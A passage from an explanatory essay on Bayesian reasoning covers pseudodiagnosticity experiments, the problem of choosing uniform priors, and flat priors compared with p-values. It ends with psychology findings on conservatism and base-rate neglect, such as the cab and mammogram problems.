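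Dynomight concludes that in practice we often have to look at the data to find out which categories matter, and then ask what prior we would have given them before seeing it. Some commenters saw no problem. One said that an inconclusive prior and inconclusive data should give an inconclusive result, and compared the extra categories to asking whether a coin landed heads on a Tuesday. The commenter is right about the arithmetic but assumes that the likelihoods are equal. The coin comparison fails because the day of the week doesn't affect the coin, while people's tendency to imagine things affects how many sightings they report. Dynomight already says that dividing aliens into furry and slimy ones would change nothing.

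A commenter raised a more serious objection, arguing that the likelihood changes more than the prior in this example, and that choosing a model after seeing the data breaks the rules that justify Bayesian reasoning. Someone whose prior depends on the data can end up accepting a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The method could also reinforce a wrong answer as easily as a right one, though it looks good in a thought experiment where everyone already agrees on the answer. Dynomight replied that the post was not meant to endorse counting the data twice.

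I think the objection is right about the danger. A believer in aliens could look at the same videos, give secretive aliens 9% and imaginative witnesses 1%, and arrive at 90% for aliens. Nobody wrote down either pair of numbers before seeing the evidence, and it is hard to remember what one would have thought. But keeping the first model would be worse, because its likelihoods were wrong. The commenter suggests using some of the reports to choose the categories and updating only on the rest, which is a good compromise when there are enough reports.

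### Do people check the other likelihood?

Calculating P(D) requires the probability of the data under the alternatives, and many people don't look for it. In 1979 Michael Doherty, Clifford Mynatt, Ryan Tweney and Michael Schiavo gave people two hypotheses and two pieces of data, and let them look up any two of the four likelihoods. People could get a likelihood ratio only by looking up the same piece of data under both hypotheses, but the overwhelming majority chose other pairs and drew conclusions anyway. The researchers called this pseudodiagnosticity.

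Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, repeated the experiment with 167 psychology students. Each student imagined being a diver who has found a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle. It comes from one of two islands, which have each registered about 1,000 pots, so the priors are equal. Stickers covered these percentages, and the student could peel off two:

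| | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Pots with a wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Pots with a curved handle | 52% | 58% |

Most pots from Coral Island have each feature, but both features are more common on Shell Island. If the features are independent, the probability that the pot came from Shell Island is 55%. A student who looks up the features only for Coral Island may conclude that the pot came from there.

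With the first pot, only 20% of the control group and 26% of a second group compared the islands on the same feature. All the students then learned the right answer and tried three more pots. By the fourth pot, the control group had improved only to 33%. The second group, who also had to peel off a third sticker each time that always completed a useful pair, reached 71%. Feedback alone did little partly because a bad method often gives the right island by luck. In the control group, 41 students chose a useless pair for the third pot but still got the answer right, and all 41 chose a useless pair again for the fourth.

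*On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes a 1982 experiment by Kern and Doherty in which medical students did no better. The 65 students, all near the end of their training, had to decide which of two equally common diseases a patient with a fever and a rash had. They knew that 84% of people with disease A get the rash, and they could look up one more number. Only 11 students asked for the comparable number for the other disease, such as the percentage of people with disease B who get the rash, in both problems they saw. Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff also reported such pseudodiagnostic choices in 1983. In another paper that year, they called neglecting the likelihood of the evidence under the alternative hypothesis a "powerful metabias".

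People may choose badly because they think they already know the missing number. If they assume the two likelihoods must sum to 100%, they will infer from a rash in 84% of people with disease A that 16% of people with disease B have one. The 1996 paper tested this explanation by prominently telling 155 students that the numbers could sum to anything. More of them than usual chose well, so this mistake may explain part of the effect, but many still chose badly.

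Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, argue that the supposedly useless choice is often the best one. Their argument relies on the patient having both symptoms. Suppose 65% of people with disease A have the first symptom, and the other three percentages are unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Each unknown percentage then averages 50%, so disease A already has a probability of 0.65/(0.65 + 0.50), or 57%. Finding out how common the second symptom is in disease A could change that probability a lot, because a very low number would make disease A improbable. Crupi and colleagues calculate that this choice raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 5 for looking up the first symptom in disease B.

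People's choices fit this analysis fairly well. In an experiment where the starting value was 65%, 59% of choices were for the second symptom under the same hypothesis. When the starting value was 35%, which makes it better to look at the other hypothesis, 57% of choices were for that. So the experiments don't show that most people choose irrationally, but Crupi and colleagues accept that they don't show people choosing for the right reasons either. Their calculation also needs a uniform prior over the unknown percentages, which would be a poor assumption for a doctor who knows that most diseases don't cause a rash.

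People choose much better questions when they can see both likelihoods. Given a list of features with the percentages for Gloms and Fizos side by side, they tend to ask about those that best distinguish the two. The 1996 paper also cites an experiment by Trope and Mackie in which people came up with useful questions only when the experimenters named the alternative hypothesis. Interpreting the answers is harder. McKenzie reports a study with likelihoods like those for hula hoops, where the probability of a Glom should be 64% after a "no" and 17% after a "yes". Participants answered 62% and 27%.

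## Is a uniform prior a neutral starting point?

In their calculation, Crupi and colleagues treated a percentage that nobody had looked up as equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100%. This is a uniform, or flat, prior, which gives equal probability to every hypothesis on a list or to every interval of the same width on a scale. It is neutral only with respect to that list or scale, although it seems the obvious choice for someone with no opinion. A uniform prior on another list or scale for the same question can give a different answer.

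### How equal priors became the default

The English clergyman Thomas Bayes wanted to find the chance that an event's probability lies between two given values, knowing only how many times the event has happened and failed to happen. After Bayes died, his friend Richard Price found a solution among his papers and sent it to the Royal Society. In his covering letter to Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763), Price explains that Bayes first assumed that the unknown probability was equally likely to fall in any two intervals of the same width. Bayes then worried that not everyone would find this assumption reasonable, and rewrote the proof to avoid relying on it.

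In the rewritten proof, someone throws a ball onto a level table, where it is equally likely to stop anywhere, and draws a line through its stopping place parallel to one of the sides. They then throw a second ball n times, and the event happens each time that ball stops on a chosen side of the line. The event's probability is the fraction of the table on that side. Its prior is uniform because the first ball is equally likely to stop anywhere, so up to this point Bayes did not need to argue from ignorance.

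Bayes gives the argument from ignorance in a note after the proof. With the table, every possible number of successes in n throws is equally probable beforehand. For the coin tossed five times, a uniform prior likewise gives each of the six possible totals of heads a probability of 1/6. Bayes thought we should treat any completely unknown event this way, because we have "no reason to think" that it will happen one possible number of times rather than another. This is a better argument than the one he set aside, since it is about totals that anyone can count rather than a scale for an unobservable probability. If the possible totals are equally probable for every number of throws, the prior has to be uniform.

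The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found the same solution independently, and *Maximum Entropy* (2009) credits him with stating it far more clearly. *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986) describes his memoir as the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, the old name for reasoning from data to hypotheses. Laplace's rule was that the probabilities of the possible causes of an event are proportional to the probabilities of the event under each cause. Under this rule, a hypothesis's posterior is its likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods, which is the posterior it would have if all the hypotheses had started equally probable. For the positive mammogram, this equal-prior answer is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.096), or 89%, although the correct posterior is 7.8%.

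Laplace knew that causes can have different priors, and later allowed for this by weighting them. *Maximum Entropy* describes his advice to give each of N causes a probability of 1/N as meant for people who don't know the priors. The economist John Maynard Keynes later named this advice the principle of indifference. Norton (2008) states it in *Ignorance and Indifference* without mentioning probability: if we have no grounds for preferring any one of several outcomes, we should believe each equally.

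The principle doesn't specify how to list the outcomes. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* discusses Jean d'Alembert's mistake about the chance of getting at least one head in two tosses. D'Alembert counted three cases (heads on the first toss, tails then heads, and two tails), because a head on the first toss makes the second unnecessary. If these are equally probable, the answer is 2/3. Laplace pointed out that the first case has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, so the answer is 3/4. That is correct, but it relies on knowing how coins behave. Laplace defined equally possible cases as those we are "equally undecided about", and someone who knew nothing about coins could be equally undecided about d'Alembert's three.

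### One square, two answers

Suppose we know only that a square's side is between 0 and 2 metres long. Under a uniform prior on the side, the probability that it is shorter than 1 metre is 1/2. The area is then between 0 and 4 square metres, and under a uniform prior on the area, the probability that it is less than 1 square metre is 1/4. But the side is shorter than 1 metre exactly when the area is less than 1 square metre, so the two priors give the same claim different probabilities. If the square is one face of a cube, a uniform prior on the volume gives a third answer, 1/8.

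The answers differ because squaring stretches the upper part of the scale. Sides from 1 to 2 metres make up half the range of sides, but the corresponding areas, from 1 to 4 square metres, make up three quarters of the range of areas. A flat prior on the side therefore favors small areas, with a density of 1/(4√a) for an area a. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) raises the same problem for reciprocals and logarithms. Someone who knows very little about a quantity also knows very little about its logarithm, but no prior can be flat for both.

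The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave a geometrical version. He asked how probable it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's two ends are uniformly distributed around the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the center is uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the circle's area. Norton notes that Bertrand took such contradictions to show that the question was badly posed.

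A uniform prior depends on how we list the possibilities. In an example from Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, so equal priors give France a probability of 1/3. If we combine the last two into "the British Isles", it becomes 1/2. One list may be better than the other, but being more detailed isn't enough to favor the list of three, because we could also divide France into regions.

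Norton rebuts this reply with an example from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A glass contains water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water is too. A uniform prior on the first ratio gives a probability of 1/3 that the glass contains less water than wine, while a uniform prior on the second gives 2/3. Swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns each description into the other, so any reason for preferring one is an equally good reason for preferring the other.

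The only answer that treats water and wine alike is 1/2, which neither uniform prior gives. A density proportional to 1/x, where x is either ratio, gives 1/2, and so does a uniform prior on the proportion of wine in the glass, which runs from 1/3 to 2/3. These two priors disagree slightly about other questions, such as whether the ratio of water to wine is below 3/4, so treating water and wine alike doesn't determine a unique prior.

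### Can probabilities represent ignorance?

Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about where the man comes from has no more reason to believe "France" than "not France", and the same is true of Ireland and Great Britain. If these were probabilities, each country would get 1/2, and the three would add up to 3/2, more than the maximum of 1. Norton instead gives a single value, I, to every claim that is neither certain nor impossible, so "France" and "France or Ireland" both have the value I. On this view, equal probabilities express partial knowledge, because assigning them properly requires knowing enough to choose the right list of possibilities.

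The philosopher Roger White defends a weaker principle of indifference, under which two claims have equal probability if the evidence supports them equally. This doesn't imply that the evidence supports every item on a list equally whenever there is little evidence. The square illustrates this. Suppose the evidence equally supports a side below 1 metre and a side above 1 metre, and also equally supports areas of 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 square metres. An area of 1 to 4 then has the same support as an area of 0 to 1, which has the same support as an area of 1 to 2. So "1 to 4" is no better supported than "1 to 2", even though it also includes areas of 2 to 4.

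White finds this absurd. Because it follows without any mention of probabilities, the mistake must be in the claims of equal support, at least one of which is false even if nobody can tell which. Norton accepts the conclusion, since he would give both ranges the value I. White's view fits better with how people would bet, because a bet on "1 to 4" wins whenever a bet on "1 to 2" does, and most people would pay more for it.

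But neither view gives us a prior for the square. White's principle is hard to apply if we can't tell which possibilities have equal support, and we can't use Norton's I in Bayes' theorem, which multiplies and divides numbers.

### Symmetry, entropy and Jeffreys's rule

The physicist Edwin Jaynes hoped to find the right prior from the symmetries of a problem. If we can redescribe a problem without changing it, the prior shouldn't change either. Renaming n outcomes doesn't change the problem, so each outcome gets probability 1/n. For an unknown length of time, Jaynes required the prior to have the same form in minutes as in seconds. Only a density proportional to 1/t meets this requirement, and it makes 1 to 10 seconds as probable as 10 to 100 seconds. For Bertrand's chord, Jaynes required that the answer not depend on the exact size or position of the circle, and got 1/2.

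Norton objects that switching from minutes to seconds is not a perfect symmetry like switching water and wine. Two people who measure the same time in different units know that one of their numbers will be 60 times the other, so they are not in exactly the same state of knowledge. Jaynes could reply that this hardly matters if neither person has any idea how long it is.

A more serious problem is that symmetries can conflict. Suppose we know only that x is between 0 and 1. Then 1 − x is also between 0 and 1, and a prior that is the same for both must have its median at 0.5. The quantity 1 − √(2x − x²) is also between 0 and 1, and applying the same formula to it gives back x. A prior that is the same for x and for this quantity must have its median at about 0.29. A prior can meet both conditions only if it gives no probability to values between 0.29 and 0.5, and Norton proves that conditions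 like these together leave no probability anywhere. Jaynes himself wrote in 1973 that the wine-and-water problem might have too many symmetries for any solution to satisfy.

Jaynes's other method, maximum entropy, is to choose the probabilities with the highest entropy that agree with what we know. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is higher the more evenly the probabilities are spread. If we know only the list of outcomes, the probabilities are equal. If we also know that a die's rolls average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, they rise from about 5% for a one to 35% for a six. This is a sensible way to use a known fact without assuming much else. But we still have to supply the list, or the scale if the quantity is continuous, so the method doesn't help us choose between the square's side and its area.

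Harold Jeffreys found a rule that gives the same result on any scale. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the planned data can distinguish neighboring values of the unknown quantity. A change of scale alters the density and the square root of the information by the same factor, so a person working with the side and another working with the area will agree. For a coin's rate of heads θ, the rule gives a density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which favors rates near 0 and 1. After four heads in five tosses, the posterior mean is 75%, compared with 71% under a uniform prior.

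But the prior now depends on the experiment. If someone plans to measure the square's side with a normally distributed error of fixed size, the rule gives a flat prior for the side. If they plan to measure the area with such an error, it gives a flat prior for the area. The probability that the side is below 1 metre is again 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Similarly, the two researchers who planned to stop the tea-tasting test at different points would have different priors and reach different posteriors from the same six cups. Jeffreys's rule is a useful convention for a particular experiment, but it is hard to see the prior it gives as a description of what someone believed beforehand.

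### Accuracy and random sampling

Pettigrew's *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference* offers a different defense of equal probabilities, based on accuracy. A standard measure of inaccuracy compares each probability with 1 if the outcome is true and 0 if it is false, then adds up the squared differences. Someone who gives France, Ireland and Great Britain 1/3 each scores 0.67 wherever the man comes from. Someone who gives France 1/2 and the others 1/4 each scores 0.38 if he is French but 0.88 if he isn't. Equal probabilities have the lowest worst-case score, so they suit someone who wants above all to avoid being badly wrong.

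This justifies equal probabilities only for very cautious people, and only once they have chosen a list. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that the resulting probabilities can make it impossible to learn from experience. Six coin tosses have 64 possible sequences of heads and tails. If each has probability 1/64, the probability of heads on the sixth toss is 1/2 whatever the first five were. With the same kind of prior over longer sequences, it would still be 1/2 after a thousand heads in a row. Bayes, in his note, used a different uniform prior, which gives equal probability to each total number of heads. This prior allows learning: after four heads in five tosses, the probability of another head is 5/7.

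Pettigrew has since weakened the claim that rationality requires priors that prevent learning. *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022) argues only that rationality permits them.

In *Replacing P-values with frequentist posterior probabilities of replication*, Llewelyn (2019) defends uniform priors for random sampling. Llewelyn imagines 101 regions, where 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100% of people carry a genetic marker. Assistants draw 100,000 record cards at random from each region, replacing each card after copying it, and put each region's copies in a separate box. A scientist gets one unlabelled box and has to estimate the share of carriers from a small sample of its cards. Llewelyn argues that all the boxes have the same prior because they contain the same number of cards, even though some regions have far more people than others. Llewelyn also argues that anyone who asks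 how a study would turn out if it continued almost indefinitely is in the scientist's position.

But the number of cards in a box doesn't determine how likely the scientist is to get that box. If someone picks one of the 101 boxes at random, each has a prior of 1/101, for the same kind of reason that the prior is uniform on Bayes's table. If someone instead picks a person at random and fetches the box for that person's region, the more populous regions have higher priors. Llewelyn does accept that population sizes matter to a scientist who samples from the regions directly. Random sampling gives us the likelihoods, but to get the prior we also need to know how the box was chosen.

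Llewelyn's *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication* (2025) explicitly assumes a uniform prior. It divides a finite range of blood pressures into intervals of 0.01 millimetres of mercury and gives each the same probability. The range is finite so that the probabilities can sum to 1, which equal probabilities over an infinite range cannot do. But equal intervals of blood pressure are unequal intervals of its logarithm, so this prior is not uniform over the logarithm.

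### Why a flat prior reproduces the p-value

In data analysis, the flat prior often covers every number from minus infinity to infinity. Suppose that a study estimates an effect θ, such as how much a drug lowers blood pressure, and gets an estimate y. The error in y is normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ, called the standard error. As a function of θ, the likelihood is proportional to

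exp(−(y − θ)² / 2σ²)

A flat prior multiplies this by a constant, so the posterior is a normal curve with its center at y and a standard deviation of σ. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the posterior probability that the true effect is below zero is

P(θ < 0 | y) = Φ((0 − y)/σ) = Φ(−y/σ)

A one-sided p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as high as y if the true effect is zero:

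P(estimate ≥ y | θ = 0) = 1 − Φ(y/σ) = Φ(−y/σ)

The two results are the same because the normal curve is symmetrical and depends only on the distance between y and θ. The probability of a true effect of zero or less, under a curve centred on y, therefore equals the probability of an estimate of y or more, under a curve centred on zero. In Llewelyn's 2025 example, a treatment lowers blood pressure by an estimated average of 2 mmHg, with a standard error of 1. The one-sided p-value is 0.023, so under a flat prior the probability that the treatment lowers blood pressure is 97.7%.

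*On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) describes how statisticians came to rely on this kind of agreement. In 1810 Laplace proved that the average of many observations has an approximately normal distribution. With enough observations the distribution is so narrow that the prior hardly matters, and Laplace mostly stopped mentioning it. Later in the century, Francis Edgeworth and Karl Pearson regarded arguing directly from the distribution of errors as a shortcut to a Bayesian answer with roughly uniform priors. The equality may also help explain why so many people misread p-values as probabilities of hypotheses.

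For proportions, the one-sided p-value and the posterior probability are only approximately equal. If 45 out of 100 people have a marker, Llewelyn calculates a one-sided p-value of 0.184 against a true rate of 50%, and a posterior probability of 0.185 that the true rate is 50% or more.

The equality fails completely if the prior puts a lump of probability on an effect of exactly zero, a case that *Statistical significance and its critics* (2022) discusses. Suppose that zero has a prior of 1/2 and that the other half is spread in a normal curve around zero. A study then gets a two-sided p-value of 0.05, which means that an estimate this far from zero in either direction would occur 5% of the time if there were no effect. The posterior probability of exactly zero depends on the width of the curve:

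| Standard deviation of the curve | Posterior probability of exactly zero |
|---|---|
| 3 standard errors | 36% |
| 10 standard errors | 60% |
| 100 standard errors | 94% |

Widening the prior curve over effect sizes to be more neutral about them favors the hypothesis of no effect. "Some effect" is a composite hypothesis, so its likelihood is an average over possible effect sizes, weighted by the curve. A wide curve gives most of the weight to enormous effects that would almost never produce the observed estimate.

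### When a flat prior is too confident

In a blog post that quotes his 2012 article, the statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example of how a flat prior can lead to overconfidence. A sociologist found in survey data that 56% of the children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents, and reported a p-value below 0.02. The reported comparison was the most significant of several, and a better analysis gave a two-sided p-value of about 0.2. With a flat prior, that p-value implies a 90% probability that attractive parents really are more likely to have girls.

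Gelman doesn't believe this and wouldn't bet on it at 9 to 1. Many studies of the sex ratio have found that factors such as ethnicity, the mother's age and the season of birth change the probability of a girl by less than half a percentage point, so an effect of several points is implausible. With a prior centered on zero that treats such large effects as unlikely, Gelman gets a probability of around 60%.

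We can calculate how the result depends on the prior. Suppose the prior is a normal curve centered on zero with standard deviation τ. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives a normal posterior with mean yτ²/(σ² + τ²) and variance σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²). The probability that the true effect is positive is therefore

P(θ > 0 | y) = Φ((y/σ) × τ/√(σ² + τ²))

A two-sided p-value of 0.2 means that y/σ is 1.28. If τ is half the standard error, the second factor is 0.447, and Φ(1.28 × 0.447) = Φ(0.573), or about 72%. Other values of τ give these results:

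| Standard deviation of the prior | Probability that the effect is positive |
|---|---|
| Infinite (flat prior) | 90% |
| 1 standard error | 82% |
| 1/2 of a standard error | 72% |
| 1/5 of a standard error | 60% |
| 1/12 of a standard error | 54% |

A commenter on Gelman's post puts the standard error at about 6 percentage points. A prior standard deviation of half that, 3 points, is far larger than the known effects on the sex ratio, so even 72% is too high. The half-point standard deviation in the last row is closer to what the earlier studies suggest.

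These percentages are also predictions of how often such conclusions would be right. Suppose the true effects in some field are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of half a standard error. Among positive estimates with a two-sided p-value of 0.2, the true effect would then be negative about 28% of the time, not the 10% implied by a flat prior. Gelman adds that under a flat prior, an estimate just one standard error from zero, about what one would expect from chance alone, would give odds of about 5 to 1 that the true effect has the same sign as the estimate.

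A flat prior treats a difference of 20 percentage points as no less plausible than one of 0.2, which is why adding information about the size of the effect makes us less certain. The 90% is correct for someone who knows nothing else, but it is wrong here because other studies make large effects implausible. Gelman also argues that 90% is absurd because chance alone would produce a result this strong 20% of the time, but a commenter rightly objects that this isn't why the figure is wrong.

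Another commenter worried that discounting surprising results because of a prior is just confirmation bias. He preferred to report a likelihood ratio, as likelihoodists do. By his calculation, the ratio for the two small effects he considered is only about 1.1, so the study hardly helps to decide between them. Gelman replied that he had never suggested ignoring the data, only being very careful with posteriors from a noninformative prior.

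### Choosing a default prior

Many analyses still start from a default prior, which is meant for general use and isn't supposed to express anyone's particular beliefs. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) accepts that such priors can be useful but warns about improper ones, whose total probability is infinite. A flat prior over all numbers is improper. It causes no trouble for the normal measurement, but with other data the posterior can be improper too, so the analyst has to check that the evidence term is finite.

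Statisticians often model a success rate θ through its log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success, which can be any number. A flat prior on the log-odds is equivalent to a prior density on θ proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). If the tea-tasting student gets five cups out of five right, for example, the evidence term would be the area under θ⁴/(1 − θ). That area is infinite because the curve rises too fast near θ = 1, so the calculation gives no posterior.

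A very wide but proper prior avoids this problem but can still be a bad choice. A normal prior on the log-odds with a standard deviation of 10 gives a 65% probability that the success rate is below 1% or above 99%, even though the prior looks vague. Analysts can often catch such mistakes before looking at the real data by working out what a prior implies for quantities that are easier to judge, or by simulating data from it.

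Many applied statisticians now recommend a weakly informative prior, which allows every realistic value but makes absurd ones improbable. Gelman favors a suggestion by the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and Charles Poole to use real prior information to limit posterior probabilities. Gelman notes that effects in epidemiology typically lie between −1 and 1 on the log-odds scale, so they multiply the odds of a disease by between 0.37 and 2.7. A normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 puts about 95% of its probability in that range. This prior would be a poor default where large effects are common, so researchers still have to know something about their subject.

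A flat prior does little harm when the data are much more precise than the background knowledge. If plausible effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation ten times the standard error, the factor in the formula above is 0.995, and a two-sided p-value of 0.2 still gives a posterior probability of 90%. In a small study of a small effect, the choice of prior matters much more, so it is worth reporting results for a range of priors.

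## What do people answer when they are given a prior and a likelihood?

In most experiments on Bayesian reasoning, the problem states the prior, so participants only have to combine it with the evidence. Psychologists found in the 1960s that people give too little weight to the evidence, and in the 1970s that they give too little weight to the prior. Both findings have held up, though they sound contradictory, and the same person can make both errors in a single answer.

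### Too little from the evidence

The psychologist Ward Edwards gave a well-known example in 1968. Two urns each hold millions of poker chips. One is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is 70% blue and 30% red. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. How probable is it that this is the mostly red urn? Most people say about 70% or 80%, according to Benjamin's long review of such experiments, *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*.

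The correct answer is 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red urn by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, and the other four red chips multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. An answer of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, which a single red chip would justify. People move away from the prior in the right direction but by less than the data warrant, which Edwards called conservatism.

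Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists who became famous for their work on errors of judgment, showed in 1972 how little the size of the sample can matter. They used two decks of cards. In one, two thirds of the cards carried one symbol and one third carried another, and in the other deck the proportions were reversed. Different groups of people learned about samples of different sizes, always with the same 2 to 1 split:

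| Cards drawn | Correct probability of the matching deck | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 70% |
| 40 and 20 | 99.9999% | 70% |

People seem to have based their answers on the proportion of cards, although only the difference between the two counts affects the posterior here. This result is unusually extreme, because in most other experiments a larger sample does make people more confident, though much less than it should.

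Part of the effect could come from a reluctance to give answers near 0 or 100%. *The Bayesian Sampler* describes the same avoidance of extremes in simple probability estimates, where people don't have to combine evidence. But this can't be the whole explanation. Dale Griffin and Tversky told people that a coin landed heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and gave them samples such as 3 heads out of 3 flips and 10 heads out of 17. Both samples have 3 more heads than tails, so the correct answer for both is 77%. The median answer was less extreme for the larger sample, and a dislike of extreme numbers alone would not produce that difference.

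### Too little from the prior

The urns had equal priors, so they could not show whether people use a prior properly. Kahneman and Tversky tested this with descriptions of engineers and lawyers in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (a 1972 research bulletin, published as an article in 1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and that five of these, chosen at random, would follow. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 who enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

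The exact likelihoods in this problem are unknown, because nobody has measured how often engineers fit Jack's description. They aren't needed here, because the likelihood ratio is the same for both groups. The groups' posterior odds should therefore differ only by the ratio of their prior odds, which is (70/30)/(30/70), or 5.4. If the group given the 30% prior answers 50%, the group given the 70% prior should answer 84%. The average answers were actually 50% and 55%.

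Participants understood the priors. When asked about a man chosen at random, with no description, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. Kahneman and Tversky also described Dick, a married man of 30 who was able, motivated and popular with colleagues. They wrote the description to give no information about his profession, so the answers should again have been 30% and 70%, but both groups gave a median of 50%. Later experiments with uninformative descriptions had mixed results, and in some people went back to the prior, so the result for Dick is weaker evidence than the result for Jack.

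In another of their studies, participants already knew the prior. A personality sketch described Tom W. as intelligent, orderly and uncreative, with little sympathy for other people. Over 95% of 114 psychology graduate students thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a similar group estimated that humanities and education together had about three times as many students as computer science. The psychology students also thought that predictions based on the kind of test behind the sketch would name the right field out of nine only 23% of the time.

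The cab problem, also by Kahneman and Tversky, includes every number needed to calculate the answer. In a city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A cab causes an accident at night and drives away, and a witness says it was Blue. In a test under similar conditions, the witness identified each color correctly 80% of the time. The problem is to estimate the probability that the cab was Blue.

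P(Blue | witness says Blue) = 0.15 × 0.80 / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 = 41%

When Maya Bar-Hillel gave a version of this problem to people who had finished high school, only about 10% came close to 41%. The most common answer, given by 36%, was 80%. In the wording that *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* quotes, half of the cabs in the court's test were Blue, so the witness would have been right about 80% of the cabs he called Blue during the test. That makes 80% the correct answer for the test, but not for a city where only 15% of cabs are Blue. Other researchers have found the same pattern when 99% of the cabs are one color and 1% are the other, where the correct answer is about 4%.

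Doctors make the same error. In 1978 Ward Casscells, Arno Schoenberger and Thomas Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease, if nothing is known about the person's symptoms. If the test detects every case, testing 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is 2%. Only 11 of the 60 got this right, and 27 said 95%. When Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in 2014 with 61 doctors and students at a Boston hospital, 14 were right and 27 said 95%.

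David Eddy reported a similar result in 1982, using the original version of the mammogram problem. The correct answer is also just under 8%, but about 95 out of 100 doctors said around 75%. This result is often quoted, but Eddy described the doctors only as an informal sample and gave few details, so the two Boston studies are better evidence.

### One equation for both errors

The economist David Grether found a convenient way to measure both errors at once. Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, let people's answers follow Bayes' theorem in its odds form, but with a separate weight on each part:

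log(posterior odds) = d × log(prior odds) + c × log(likelihood ratio)

Without logarithms, this is

posterior odds = (prior odds)^d × (likelihood ratio)^c

In the equation log(posterior odds) = d × log(prior odds) + c × log(likelihood ratio), Bayes' theorem is the case where d and c are both 1. If c is below 1, people treat the evidence as weaker than it is, which is called conservatism. If d is below 1, they treat the prior as less informative than it is, which is called base-rate neglect. With equal priors, log(prior odds) is zero, so d has no effect and any error must come from c. In Edwards's urn problem, an answer of 70% corresponds to a c of 1/4, because 70% is the correct answer after one red chip and the sample provides four red chips' worth of evidence.

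For the engineers and lawyers, we can estimate d without knowing the likelihoods. The two groups' posterior odds should differ by a factor of 5.4^d. They differed by a factor of (55/45)/(50/50), or 1.2, which gives a d of about 0.12. This estimate is rough because it comes from averages, but it is close to complete neglect of the prior.

In Grether's experiment, participants saw six draws from one of two sources, with known priors of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, and guessed which source it was. Some were offered a bonus for a correct guess. Inexperienced participants and those without a financial incentive neglected the priors, as Kahneman and Tversky had predicted. The evidence of neglect was less clear for the other participants.

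### What a weight of zero means

If d is zero, the prior odds become 1 to 1 whatever prior the problem states, because any positive number raised to the power of zero is 1. This is a uniform prior over the two hypotheses. If the person also gives the evidence its full weight, they arrive at the equal-prior answer.

Kharratzadeh and Shultz (2015), in *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, make the same point for any number of hypotheses. They equate ignoring the priors completely with following Laplace's original rule. They describe partial neglect as averaging out the priors, which brings them closer to a uniform distribution and raises their entropy.

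Grether's equation shows how this flattening works. A person with a weight between zero and one gives the same answer as someone who uses Bayes' theorem correctly but starts from a prior closer to 50%. The table applies different weights to the mammogram problem, with its prior of 1% and likelihood ratio of 8.3:

| Weight on the prior (d) | Prior the answer implies | Answer after a positive mammogram |
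|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7.8% |
| 0.88 | 1.7% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 35% |
| 0.43 | 12% | 54% |
| 0 | 50% | 89% |

Even modestly underweighting the prior changes the answer a lot, because the prior is so far from 50%. With a weight of 0.6 on the prior, the answer is more than four times the correct value.

With more than two hypotheses, applying the weight d means raising each prior to the power d and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the drawer of coins, the priors for types A, B and C were 40%, 40% and 20%. A weight of one half turns them into 37%, 37% and 26%, and a weight of zero makes them all 33%. As the weight falls toward zero, the priors move closer together but keep their order.

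The equivalence is only between answers. A person with a low d may not have considered the hypotheses and judged them equally probable, since several wrong calculations can lead to the same number.

### How large are the weights?

Benjamin pooled many experiments with urns, balls and poker chips to estimate the weights. When people saw a whole sample at once and the priors were equal, the average weight on the evidence was 0.20, or 0.38 in the experiments that paid people for accuracy. Conservatism was much milder when the sample was a single draw, with an average weight of 0.70, and it got worse as samples grew.

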